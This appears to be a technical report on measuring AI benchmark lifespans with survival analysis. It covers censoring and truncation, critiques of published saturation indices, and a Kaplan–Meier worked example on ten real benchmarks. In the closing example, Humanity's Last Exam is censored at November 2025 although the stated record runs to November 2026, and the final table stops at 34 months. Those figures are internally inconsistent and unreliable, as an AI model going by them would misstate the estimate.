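# Measuring how long AI benchmarks last with survival analysis

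## Benchmarks, saturation and unfinished lifespans

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. One well-known benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), is a multiple-choice exam on subjects including history, genetics, astronomy and international law. Random guessing scores about 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best language model when MMLU appeared in 2020 was GPT-3, which scored 43.9%. By 2023, GPT-4 had scored 86.4%.

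Both numbers are frontier scores, meaning the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date. A frontier score is a running maximum, so a weak new model doesn't change it. It includes only reported results, which are incomplete. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but published scores fill only 42% of the cells in its table.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and it no longer distinguishes between them. The growth curve that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits to MMLU, for example, levels off at 94%. Near such a ceiling, a one-point difference between two models may be noise. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use a separate term, stagnation, for cases where the best models are indistinguishable but still some way below the ceiling. They also point out that saturation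 can be good news, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a saturated benchmark still has some use as a coarse filter.

### Who needs a benchmark to last

Developers and their customers use benchmark scores to choose between models and to decide what to deploy. A benchmark that gives every candidate the same score doesn't help with either decision. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the gap between the top models is shrinking, so a benchmark must detect smaller differences than before to separate first place from fifth.

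Forecasters want one scale on which to plot AI progress over many years, but single benchmarks seldom last long enough to provide it. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that AI systems often solve a benchmark within a couple of years.

Finally, regulators write rules that outlast most benchmarks. In their June 2026 slides on the saturation study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out when a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk, among the governance decisions that benchmarks drive. They add that regulation requires stable measurement tools. If a rule sets its threshold on a benchmark that has since saturated, every new frontier model will fall on the same side of that threshold.

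All three groups want to know how long they can expect a benchmark to stay informative. Averaging benchmark lifespans is difficult because many benchmarks are still informative when the average is calculated, so their full lifespans are not yet known.

### Three dates and five lines

Every measurement of a benchmark's lifespan depends on three dates. The launch is the day the benchmark became available. The event is the dated change that ends the lifespan under the study's definition, such as the day the frontier score first passed 90%. The end of record is the last date the study's data cover. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a standard introduction written for cancer researchers, insist that a study state what its event is and when observation starts and stops, and the same advice applies to benchmark studies.

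The five invented benchmarks below can be drawn on a chart with calendar time running from left to right and one horizontal line per benchmark. Each line begins at the benchmark's launch. Three lines stop at a cross, which marks the event. The other two continue to a vertical line at the right-hand edge, which marks the end of record on 1 January 2026. What happens to those two benchmarks after that date is unknown.

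| Benchmark | Launch | Event | Observed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2020 | January 2022 | 24 months |
| B | January 2021 | January 2022 | 12 months |
| C | January 2022 | January 2025 | 36 months |
| D | January 2021 | none yet | more than 60 months |
| E | July 2024 | none yet | more than 18 months |

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, first shifts all the lines left so that they start at the same point. The horizontal axis then shows time since launch instead of the calendar date.

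There are two easy ways to deal with D and E, and both underestimate the average lifespan. One is to drop them because their lifespans are unknown, which leaves 12, 24 and 36 months, an average of 24. The other is to treat them as if they ended on the last day of the record, which gives an average of 30. If D eventually lasts 84 months and E lasts 48, the true average is almost 41.

The two errors have different causes. Counting running benchmarks as ended shortens their lifespans and never lengthens any, so the average must fall below the true value. Dropping them biases the sample, because among benchmarks launched on the same day, those still running when the record closes are the ones that last longest. In a sample of five, chance can hide this bias. If E had saturated a week after the record closed, for example, leaving it out would have raised the average. In a large sample, dropping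 the running benchmarks reliably lowers the estimate, provided lifespans do not depend on launch date.

A large sample does not correct the bias from leaving out unfinished lifespans. The tutorial *Survival and time-to-event* uses data on 56,253 participants in a US national health survey, of whom 8,366 had died by the end of follow-up and 47,887 were still alive. It trains an ordinary prediction model only on those who had died. When tested on other people who had died, the model is off by 45 months on average, which the tutorial calls reasonable-looking. For the living, the model predicts an average survival of 102.8 months, although they had already survived 122.8. The prediction is impossible for 58.5% of them because they were known to be alive at the predicted time of death. The first test could not reveal this error because it, too, included only people who had died. Checking predicted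 benchmark lifespans only against other finished benchmarks would miss the same problem.

### Survival function, hazard and risk set

Write *T* for the lifespan of a benchmark. The survival function *S(t)* is the probability that a lifespan exceeds *t*:

*S(t) = P(T > t)*

All five invented benchmarks were observed for at least 12 months, and four of them lasted longer than that, so the natural estimate of *S*(12) is 4/5. Simple counting doesn't work for *S*(24) because nobody knows whether E will reach 24 months, so it can't be counted as either a survivor or a non-survivor.

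The solution is to ask a smaller question at each age, about only the cases under observation at that age that have not yet had the event. These cases are called the risk set. At 12 months, the risk set contains all five benchmarks. By 24 months, B has had the event and E is no longer under observation, which leaves A, C and D.

The hazard is the rate at which events occur at a given age among the cases that have survived to that age. One benchmark out of five ends at 12 months, so the estimated chance of ending at that age is 1/5. At 24 months A ends, out of a risk set of three, and the chance is 1/3. E has no event anywhere, yet it was one of the five in the first denominator, and without it the first fraction would have been 1/4. This is how an unfinished life contributes to the estimate: it counts for as long as somebody was watching it, and then it leaves. (The Kaplan–Meier estimator,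 the usual tool for unfinished lifespans, chains such fractions into an estimate of the whole survival function.)

In continuous time the hazard *h(t)* is a rate per month or per year, and the two quantities determine each other:

*S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)*

Clark and colleagues explain that survival emphasizes the event not having happened so far, while hazard emphasizes it happening now. For benchmarks, hazard is often the more natural one to argue about. Someone who thinks a benchmark is safest in its first months, while models are still far from the ceiling, expects the hazard to rise with age. Someone who thinks only the really hard benchmarks outlast the first few model generations expects it to fall.

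The simplest case is a constant hazard. If benchmarks end at a rate of 2% a month whatever their age, then *S(t) = exp(−0.02t)*, and half of them have ended after about 35 months. A benchmark that has already lasted 35 months has an even chance of lasting 35 more. This fixed period is a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and it exists only when the hazard is constant. Ord's Forethought essay also uses the term to describe how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but there it is measured in the time a human would need for the task, not calendar time.

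### Censored cases and cases that never appear

D and E are right-censored, which means we know only that their lifespans exceed a certain length, because the event had not happened when observation stopped. Most often, observation stops because the record ends. Clark and colleagues add that a patient may be lost to follow-up, or a different event may make further follow-up impossible. The equivalents for benchmarks are a leaderboard that nobody updates any more and a benchmark whose makers withdraw it. Whatever the reason, a censored benchmark stays in the data, since a minimum lifespan, such as D's 60 months, still provides a good deal of information.

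Right truncation is worse because it leaves a case out of the data altogether unless its event happened before the end of the record. Suppose an analyst collects benchmarks by searching for announcements that a benchmark has saturated. The search finds A, B and C but misses D and E, which have not saturated, and the analyst cannot tell from the list how many benchmarks are missing.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate right truncation with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March was included only if they died within about 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within about 5. Patients who took longer to die were missing from the sample.

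Whether a dataset is censored or truncated depends on how cases enter it. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by drawing the same set of delays twice. Unfinished cases are right-censored if cases enter at the first event, but are left out entirely, or truncated, if cases enter at the second. A register that logs every benchmark at launch therefore yields censored data, while a list of retired benchmarks yields truncated data, even if both draw on the same benchmarks. Dropping benchmarks that haven't yet retired from such a register needlessly turns censored data into truncated data.

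The error can be large enough to matter in practice. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of COVID-19's average incubation period in early 2020 that was 3.49 days without a correction for right truncation and 4.69 days with it. Based on the uncorrected figures, a 10-day quarantine would have seemed long enough to catch 99% of cases, but the corrected figures showed that 14 days were needed.

Corrections exist, but they cannot recover everything. Suppose a list contains only benchmarks that launched six years ago and have since ended, and 60% of them ended within two years. If the whole launch cohort (the benchmarks released in the same period) has ended by now, 60% of the cohort lasted less than two years. If only half of it has ended, the figure is 30%, yet the list looks the same. Seaman and colleagues show this in general: when some delays are longer than the longest observation window,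 truncated data determine the distribution only up to an unknown multiplying constant. Ordinary censoring at the end of a study loses much less information, because it hides the survival curve only beyond the age at which observation stopped.

### What saturation studies have reported so far

A few searches of preprints and the wider web in October 2026 turned up no study that applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator or hazard methods to the lifespans of AI benchmarks, though one may well exist. The work they did turn up describes saturation with counts, averages and fitted curves.

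*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) is the largest of these studies, covering 3,765 benchmarks. It counts active benchmarks over time and groups progress curves by shape. In one group of 378 benchmarks, early results were close to the ceiling and grew little afterwards. Only about half of the benchmarks with any reported result had results at three or more points in time, so for many of them it would be hard to date an event.

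*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* treats a score above 90% as saturation and fits a growth curve to each benchmark separately. This is a reasonable way to describe how one frontier score moved, but it gives no distribution of lifespans across benchmarks. The fitted ceilings also need some care, since the one for the coding benchmark HumanEval is 104%, which no model can score. *EvalSafetyGap* states that it does not try to reconstruct how long benchmarks take to be replaced.

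Akhtar and colleagues come closest to measuring how long benchmarks last. They compute a saturation index, which measures how tightly the top scores cluster, for 60 benchmarks aged between 1 and 114 months, and classify 29 as highly saturated. The highly saturated share is 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but they report that this difference is not statistically significant.

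These figures come from a single snapshot, so all 60 lifespans are incomplete. The 31 less saturated benchmarks are right-censored at their present age. The other 29 are interval-censored, because the event happened at an unknown date between launch and the snapshot. The share of each age group that is still unsaturated gives a crude survival curve, though Akhtar and colleagues do not present the data this way. That share is about 57% for the youngest group and about 45% for the oldest.

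That curve is strangely flat for a field where people speak of benchmarks lasting a couple of years. Perhaps the benchmarks that saturate mostly do so early and the rest last much longer. Perhaps recent benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did at the same age, so the two groups do not belong on one curve. The way the sample was selected may also be responsible. A benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, which is a form of late entry (a case comes under observation only after it has already survived for some time). Every benchmark also needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Old benchmarks that saturated and were then forgotten would have been excluded, which would make the oldest group's survival rate look higher than it was. One snapshot without event dates cannot separate these explanations.

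## What counts as the end of a benchmark's useful life

Nobody can date the end of a benchmark without first deciding what would end it. Researchers mostly use one of three events: the frontier score passes a fixed mark, models match human performance, or the best models score so close together that the benchmark no longer separates them. On the same benchmark these can fall years apart, and some may never happen. (Makers also withdraw benchmarks with faulty items, and some benchmarks simply stop collecting results, but neither of those is saturation.)

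### A fixed score

The simplest event to use is the frontier score, meaning the best score so far, reaching a threshold such as the 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. An analyst needs only dated scores and a threshold chosen in advance. The frontier score can't fall, so the event can't be reversed, which is convenient for survival analysis.

But 90% means different things on different tests. In the same paper, the growth curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, levels off at 92%, slightly below MMLU's 94%. If those ceilings are right, neither benchmark would ever count as finished under a 95% mark, even after its scores stopped rising. Test size also matters, so a 90% mark can come too early for a large, clean test and too late for a small one. On 10,000 questions, the difference between 91% and 92% is about two and a half standard errors, while on 200 questions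 it is about a third of one.

For metrics with no maximum, *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 158 benchmarks, divides every score by 1.25 times the best one observed. The best model therefore always scores 80 out of 100, and no model can reach 90.

Scores also depend on how the tester reads the answers. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one model twice on the same civics questions. The model scored 20.8% when their software searched free-form text for an option letter, and 93.9% when the instructions told it to put its final answer in a marked box. This change alone could therefore move a benchmark past the 90% mark. Using the running maximum makes errors that inflate scores more serious, because one inflated score permanently ends the benchmark's useful life.

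### Human-level performance

A second possible event is the day a model first matches human performance on the benchmark. Dating it requires a human baseline as well as dated model scores. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such baselines are often unavailable, inconsistently measured or impossible to obtain comprehensively. If a retest raises the human baseline from 70% to 80%, the date can move even though no model has changed.

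Human parity is a poor choice for the end of a benchmark's life, even with a perfect human baseline, because it doesn't show whether the benchmark can still rank models. If experts score 70% and three models score 71%, 78% and 90%, all three are above human level and the benchmark can still rank them easily. If experts score 98% and the five best models all score 85%, no model has reached human level, yet the benchmark can't rank the models at the top. The date of human parity is still worth recording as a milestone in capability.

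### Loss of separation among the top models

People who use a benchmark to choose between models care most about whether its scores separate those models. Akhtar and colleagues base their definition on this separation. Both saturation and stagnation mean that the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but saturation also requires those scores to be near the ceiling.

They turn this into a number using the five best scores on each benchmark, from *s₁* down to *s₅*. A score on a finite test is uncertain in the way an opinion poll is, and they approximate its standard error as

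*SE(s) ≈ √(s(1 − s) / n_eff)*, where *n_eff = n^α*

Here *n* is the number of test items and *α* is a setting between 0 and 1. With *α* = 1, this is the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues use *α* = 0.5, which treats a test of 400 items as if it had 20, because the 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the raw counts, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever look saturated.

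The next step compares the gap between first and fifth place with its own standard error:

*SE_Δ ≈ √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff)*

*R_norm = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ*

*S_index = exp(−R_norm²)*

A gap of zero gives an index of 1, and a gap that is large compared with the noise gives an index near 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort index values into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

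In an invented benchmark of 400 items, the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth-best scores 0.90. With *α* = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is about 0.090, *R_norm* is 0.22 and the index is about 0.95, which is very high. With the same scores and questions but *α* = 1, the standard error falls to 0.020, *R_norm* rises to 0.99 and the index falls to about 0.38, which is moderate.

This example is not unusual. Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks under other settings. Changing *α* from 0.5 to 1 keeps the benchmarks in much the same order (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same bin. Changing *α* from 0.5 to 0 leaves 23.3% in the same bin, and using the top three models instead of the top five leaves 48.3%. They conclude that the ordering is stable and that most changes are between neighbouring bins. A stable ordering is good enough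 for ranking benchmarks by saturation but not for dating an event, because an event happens when the index crosses a particular threshold.

Moving from *α* = 0.5 to *α* = 1 raises the index to the power √*n*, which is the 20th power for a benchmark with 400 items. The table shows the index at both values of *α* for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as case studies. The values for *α* = 0.5 are theirs, and those for *α* = 1 follow from their formula.

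| Benchmark | Items | Index, *α* = 0.5 | Index, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

All five change bin, three of them by more than one step. (Akhtar and colleagues picked these benchmarks to illustrate different levels of saturation, so they need not be typical of the 60.)

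The textbook formula, *α* = 1, is for two models chosen in advance, but here the two models are the best and worst of five. If five models were exactly equal in ability, chance alone would separate the top and bottom scores by about 1.6 standard errors on average. With *α* = 1, a gap of that size gives an index of roughly 0.07, so a perfectly saturated benchmark would land in the low bin. With *α* = 0.5 and 400 items, the same gap gives 0.87, which is a much more sensible value for a saturated benchmark.

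Setting *α* = 0.5 can hide real differences between models. The 3.9-point gap on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is about 2.9 ordinary standard errors. Five equally good models would seldom show a gap that large by chance, yet LiveCodeBench falls in the high-saturation bin.

The bins also fit poorly with the statistical test in the same paper. Akhtar and colleagues say they consider top models similar if the gap is within 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02 or more. By that rule, the top models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, are already similar (*R_norm* is 1.23), although they describe the exam as strongly discriminating in their case study. Their results use a much stricter threshold, counting a benchmark as saturated at an index of 0.7. Either threshold could define the event, and the two could give very different dates. The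 choice matters beyond one study, since *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has already reused the index with the same *α*, top five and bins.

A benchmark's true ceiling is rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score, *s₁*, instead. The best model is then at the ceiling by construction, so the ceiling condition in their definition is always met. A high index means only that the top models' scores are close together, whether or not they are near the maximum. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated rather than solved. A count of benchmarks with a high index therefore includes both saturated and stagnated ones.

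### Other measures of spread

Besides the 90% mark, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* defines saturation by the spread of scores. It calculates the standard deviation of scores across all models released within some window around a date, and the benchmark is saturated as this approaches zero. The method needs dated scores for the whole field, a choice of window and, in practice, a cut-off, because the standard deviation of real scores is never exactly zero.

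Defining saturation as a low standard deviation across model scores ignores measurement noise and makes the result depend on which other models were released around the same time. If four models score 93%, 93%, 92% and 92%, the standard deviation is half a point. Adding a small model that scores 60% raises it to 13 points, although the benchmark is no better at separating the leading models. The definition can also count a very hard benchmark as saturated on the day it launches, because the standard deviation is close to zero when every model scores close to zero.

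Zhu and colleagues avoid that second mistake by measuring separation and headroom (the room left for scores to rise) as two quantities. The correlation between them across the 158 benchmarks is only 0.46. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of conversational agents, scores 0.90 on separation but 0.11 on headroom. ZeroBench, a visual reasoning test, scores 0.52 on separation and 0.87 on headroom. A threshold tracks headroom and a spread measure tracks separation, so we should expect the two kinds of event to disagree.

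Their separation measure has its own flaw. One of its two parts is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst score. This share is 1.00, the maximum, on HumanEval, which Zhu and colleagues themselves list as saturated. Only four models in their data report a HumanEval score, and all six pairs differ by more than the threshold. Because the threshold shrinks with the range, four models at 95.0%, 95.1%, 95.2% and 95.3% would also get a share of 1.00. The other part, the width of the middle 80% of scores, partly makes up for this, but HumanEval still gets a better overall separation score than MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

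### What the 60 benchmarks show

Twenty-nine benchmarks have an index of at least 0.7 and are counted as highly saturated, and 14 of those are at 0.9 or above. The average index is 0.51 for benchmarks under 24 months old, 0.52 for those between 24 and 60 months, and 0.60 for those over 60 months.

According to the abstract, saturation rates increase with age, but the trend is not statistically significant. The saturated share is 42.9% in the youngest age group and 54.5% in the oldest. If each group holds about 20 benchmarks, this 11.6-point difference has a standard error of around 16 points. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the trend as suggestive rather than as a law of benchmark ageing.

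In a regression on all the benchmark properties together, age and test size are the most consistent predictors. Larger tests have lower saturation indices. This effect is partly real, because more questions resolve smaller differences, and partly built in, because the formula for the index includes the number of items. If the invented benchmark had 40,000 items instead of 400 and the same scores of 0.92 and 0.90, its index would fall from 0.95 to 0.61. The regression explains 88% of the variation, but this is not decisive, because test size is also used to calculate the index and there are only 60 cases for nine kinds of predictor.

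Expert curation looks more promising, since benchmarks written by experts are less saturated than others of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues cite the puzzle test ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that have resisted saturation despite long exposure. Crowdsourced benchmarks have higher saturation rates but are also older, while fully synthetic ones have low rates and are mostly recent. Because the effects of curation and age are hard to separate, Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert-driven design "may" help.

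Akhtar and colleagues reject, perhaps too firmly, the hypothesis that private test sets last longer because models can't memorise questions their developers have never seen. They find no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but their sample has 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 93%. The study gives no reason to think that secrecy helps, but it also had little chance of detecting a benefit.

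Controlling for age shrinks several other apparent differences between benchmarks. Multilingual benchmarks are less saturated than English-only ones, but they are also younger, with an average age of 32.9 months compared with 48.9. Highly cited benchmarks are more saturated, but the association is not significant after controlling for age. Multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks do not differ meaningfully in saturation.

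### One look at each benchmark

Almost every finding above depends on age, which is the weakest part of the design. A single snapshot records only how old each benchmark is and whether it has saturated yet. Statisticians call this current status data, and Groeneboom (2025), in *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring*, describes it as the simplest model of interval censoring. *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid* (2012) uses the example of tumours in laboratory mice. Researchers kill mice at set ages and look for tumours, which shows whether each mouse developed a tumour before that age but not when it did.

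Such data still carry information about the survival function, since the expected share already saturated at age *t* is 1 − *S(t)*. The only other thing an analyst has to assume about the shape of the curve is that the saturated share can't fall with age. The standard estimate, isotonic regression, averages neighbouring cases wherever the raw data break that rule. Here it is for eight invented benchmarks:

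| Age in months | 6 | 12 | 20 | 26 | 33 | 41 | 55 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated yet? | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Estimated share saturated | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The benchmark aged 20 months has saturated and the next two have not, so the method pools the three and estimates that one third of benchmarks have saturated by each of those ages. It also pools the benchmarks aged 41 and 55 months. The oldest benchmark has no older one to pool with, so the estimated share reaches 1 and *S*(70) is zero, based on a single case.

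The curve is flat except for three jumps, which fall at ages when somebody happened to look. *Bayesian Nonparametric Bivariate Survival Regression for Current Status Data* (2020) makes this point in general and warns that with moderate sample sizes the estimate gives little useful information about when events happen. Sixty benchmarks is a moderate sample. The hazard is even harder to estimate because a step curve has no usable slope. *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010) estimates a hazard from current status data only by assuming that event times follow a smooth distribution.

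More data would help with that problem, but it would not resolve doubts about the current status model's independence assumption. The model, as *Divide and Conquer in Non-standard Problems and the Super-efficiency Phenomenon* (2016) describes it, requires the inspection time to be independent of the event time. When one snapshot covers every benchmark, a benchmark's age at inspection is the snapshot date minus its launch date, so its lifespan must be independent of its launch date. Many people doubt this and say that benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to.

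Age and launch cohort are perfectly confounded in a single snapshot, so no regression on it can separate their effects. Inspecting the same benchmarks again two years later would help a great deal. The saturated share of the youngest group would barely change if lifespans have never changed and most saturation comes early, but it would keep rising if recent benchmarks are saturating faster. But a strong new generation of models could saturate benchmarks of every age at once, which would look like ageing.

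The five-report rule adds another distortion because it can exclude benchmarks that saturate quickly. Akhtar and colleagues applied the rule to 190 benchmarks from 61 developer reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added some benchmarks from other sources. If 100 benchmarks launch in the same year, and 40 saturate within months and lose developers' interest before reaching a fifth report, the sample includes only the other 60. If half of those have saturated by the time of the snapshot, the saturation rate is 50% in the sample but 70% across all 100.

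The bias could also run the other way. Developers have probably been working to improve their scores on a benchmark that appears in five reports, so it may stop being useful sooner than an obscure one. It is unclear which effect is larger. Akhtar and colleagues also added benchmarks of types that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones. The multilingual benchmarks are young, so the youngest and oldest groups differ in type as well as age.

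### An index that can fall again

Survival analysis assumes that an event, once it has happened, stays happened. A fixed threshold satisfies this and the saturation index doesn't.

Suppose five models score between 79% and 80% on a test of 400 items. With *α* = 0.5, the index is 0.99, and the benchmark counts as useless. Then one laboratory finds a better training method, and its new model scores 93%. The fifth-best score is still about 79%, so the gap is 14 points and the index drops to 0.18, which makes the benchmark useful. Within a year the other laboratories catch up, the top five models all score about 93%, and the index is very high again, so the benchmark is back to being useless even though its questions never changed.

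In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI as a case where stagnation can end after a breakthrough in how models are built. In their paper, they call for collecting leaderboard data repeatedly, partly to tell lasting saturation from temporary plateaus. The index can also change when, for example, a leaderboard adds a missing model or a benchmark's makers update the questions.

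Reversals also undermine the isotonic estimate, which assumes that the saturated share never falls with age. If some benchmarks really recover, the method will average out the recovery as if it were noise.

A study can still define an event from a reversible index, provided it states which event it uses. The date the index first passes 0.7 is well defined, but it marks only the first loss of separation. Requiring the index to stay above 0.7 for a year is closer to what people mean by a dead benchmark, but saturation that began in the last 12 months of the record can't yet be counted. A study can instead measure the fraction of a benchmark's life during which it can't separate the leading models. This may be the most useful of the three options for somebody choosing between models, though it doesn't give a lifespan.

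### Two lifetimes in seven weeks

OpenTWBench, a pair of tests of knowledge about Taiwan, shows how much the end of one benchmark's useful life can depend on the definition used. One of the tests, TW-Formosa-Bench, has 1,696 multiple-choice questions on everyday life there. To tune its difficulty, Huang and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 2,665 candidate questions and kept those that at least one model got wrong. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the final set, which was the target range. The researchers froze the selection on 24 August 2026.

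By 14 October, 108 models were on the public leaderboard. Only 29 were inside the band, 22 were above it, and the best scored 91.6%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark of this type has two lifetimes. Its calibration lifetime is how long the advertised difficulty stays accurate, which was about six weeks. Its discriminative lifetime is how long it separates models, and this has not ended. Scores span 91 points, or 66 among models that reliably follow the answer format.

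The distinction is useful, but the six-week figure is less certain than it sounds. The leaderboard shows that the band was out of date by 14 October, 51 days after the freeze, but not when it became so, so 51 days is an upper bound on its calibration lifetime at the top. Huang and colleagues say that the leaderboard includes frontier systems released after the freeze, but they give no release dates for the 22 models above the band, and some may already have existed in August. The seven models used for tuning were all open-weight, while Google's Gemini models now hold the top three places. If a comparable closed model was available in August, the band never described the frontier, and its calibration lifetime at the top was zero.

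The discriminative lifetime also needs a qualification, because a 66-point spread across all the models doesn't show that the test can separate the best ones. Eight models score above 85% and the best has 91.6%, so first and fifth place are less than 6.6 points apart. With *α* = 0.5, the formula of Akhtar and colleagues gives an index of at least 0.42 for that gap, which is moderate saturation or worse. Within two months of TW-Formosa-Bench's tuning, its top score had passed a 90% threshold and the benchmark was no longer within its difficulty band. It could still rank the field as a whole, but it's unclear whether it could rank the top five models.

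## Estimating a survival curve when some benchmarks are still in use

The Kaplan–Meier estimator estimates the survival function *S(t)* from both finished and unfinished lifespans. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published it in 1958. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces the same "product-limit" calculation back to 1912, and life tables (counts of births and deaths by age) back to 1662.

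### Multiplying the chances of survival

A benchmark that lasts more than 24 months must first last more than 12, so its chance of doing so is a product of two simpler chances:

*S(24) = P(T > 12) × P(T > 24 | T > 12)*

The estimator extends this to every age at which an event occurs. Put those ages in order, *t₁ < t₂ < …*, and at each age count the risk set *nᵢ* and the number of events *dᵢ*. The share that survives that age is 1 − *dᵢ/nᵢ*, and the survival estimate is the product of these shares:

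*Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)*, over all event ages *tᵢ ≤ t*

For the five invented benchmarks from the start of this report, the estimated chance of ending was 1/5 at 12 months and 1/3 at 24 months, so the estimated fraction surviving is 4/5 at 12 months and 2/3 at 24 months. At 36 months, C ends and only D is left, so the fraction is 1/2. Multiplying the three fractions gives *Ŝ*(36) ≈ 0.27.

After 36 months the curve stays flat, because D is still in use. The median lifespan is the first age at which the curve reaches one half or less, here 36 months. Dropping D and E gave an average of 24 months, and treating them as finished gave 30 months.

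The same estimator works when every lifespan is complete, because the fractions cancel and leave the ordinary share of survivors. With five finished benchmarks, for example, the estimate after the third event is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/5, which matches the two of five benchmarks left at that point.

### Ten real benchmarks

In this real example, the event for every benchmark is the first public score of 90% or more on its main test set, and the record ends on 20 November 2026. A score counts if a developer or evaluator reported it for a model, however they prompted it, but not if it came from agent software that third parties built around the model.

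The main set for the three ARC-AGI benchmarks is the semi-private one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the puzzle competition of that name, explains that the organisers report the best scores only on semi-private and private tasks, to limit overfitting and contamination from training data.

| Benchmark | Launch | First score of 90% or more | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | 6 |
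| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | none by November 2025 | more than 10 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, 98% | 14 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | July 2026, GPT-5.6, 92.5% | 16 |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | March 2023, GPT-4, 92.0% | 17 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, 91.9% | 24 |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | May 2024, GPT-4o, 90.2% | 34 |
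| MMLU | September 2020 | December 2023, Gemini Ultra, 90.0% | 39 |
| MATH | March 2021 | September 2024, o1, 94.8% | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | 73 |

GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, MATH of competition problems, and FrontierMath Tier 4 of research-level mathematics problems. Each length is the difference between two calendar months, so it can be off by almost a month.

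Some of the dates are better sourced than others. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the highest ARC-AGI-2 score was 89.2% on 9 June 2026 and 92.5% on 9 July. The FrontierMath score comes from OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT‑6 Astra*. The dates for the older benchmarks, and the launch dates of ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath Tier 4, are the commonly cited ones. They are good enough for a worked example, but anyone reusing the table should check them against the original papers and announcements.

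Some of these dates also depend on details of the rule. OpenAI measured o1's 94.8% on 500 of the MATH problems, not the full test set. HumanEval would have ended in 2023 if the rule had counted agent software built around GPT-4. Humanity's Last Exam leaves the calculation at 10 months, when Gemini 3 Pro's score was still 37.5%, and the table doesn't cover what happened to it afterwards.

No published study stands behind the estimate below, which applies the Kaplan–Meier formula to those ten lifespans.

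| Age in months | What happens | Risk set | Share surviving this age | *Ŝ(t)* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ARC-AGI-3 ends | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.47–0.99 |
| 10 | Humanity's Last Exam leaves | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47–0.99 |
| 14 | FrontierMath Tier 4 ends | 8 | 7/8 | 0.79 | 0.38–0.94 |
| 16 | ARC-AGI-2 ends | 7 | 6/7 | 0.68 | 0.29–0.88 |
| 17 | GSM8K ends | 6 | 5/6 | 0.56 | 0.21–0.81 |
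| 24 | GPQA Diamond ends | 5 | 4/5 | 0.45 | 0.14–0.72 |
| 34 | HumanEval ends | 4 | 3/4 | 0.34 | 0.08–0.63 |
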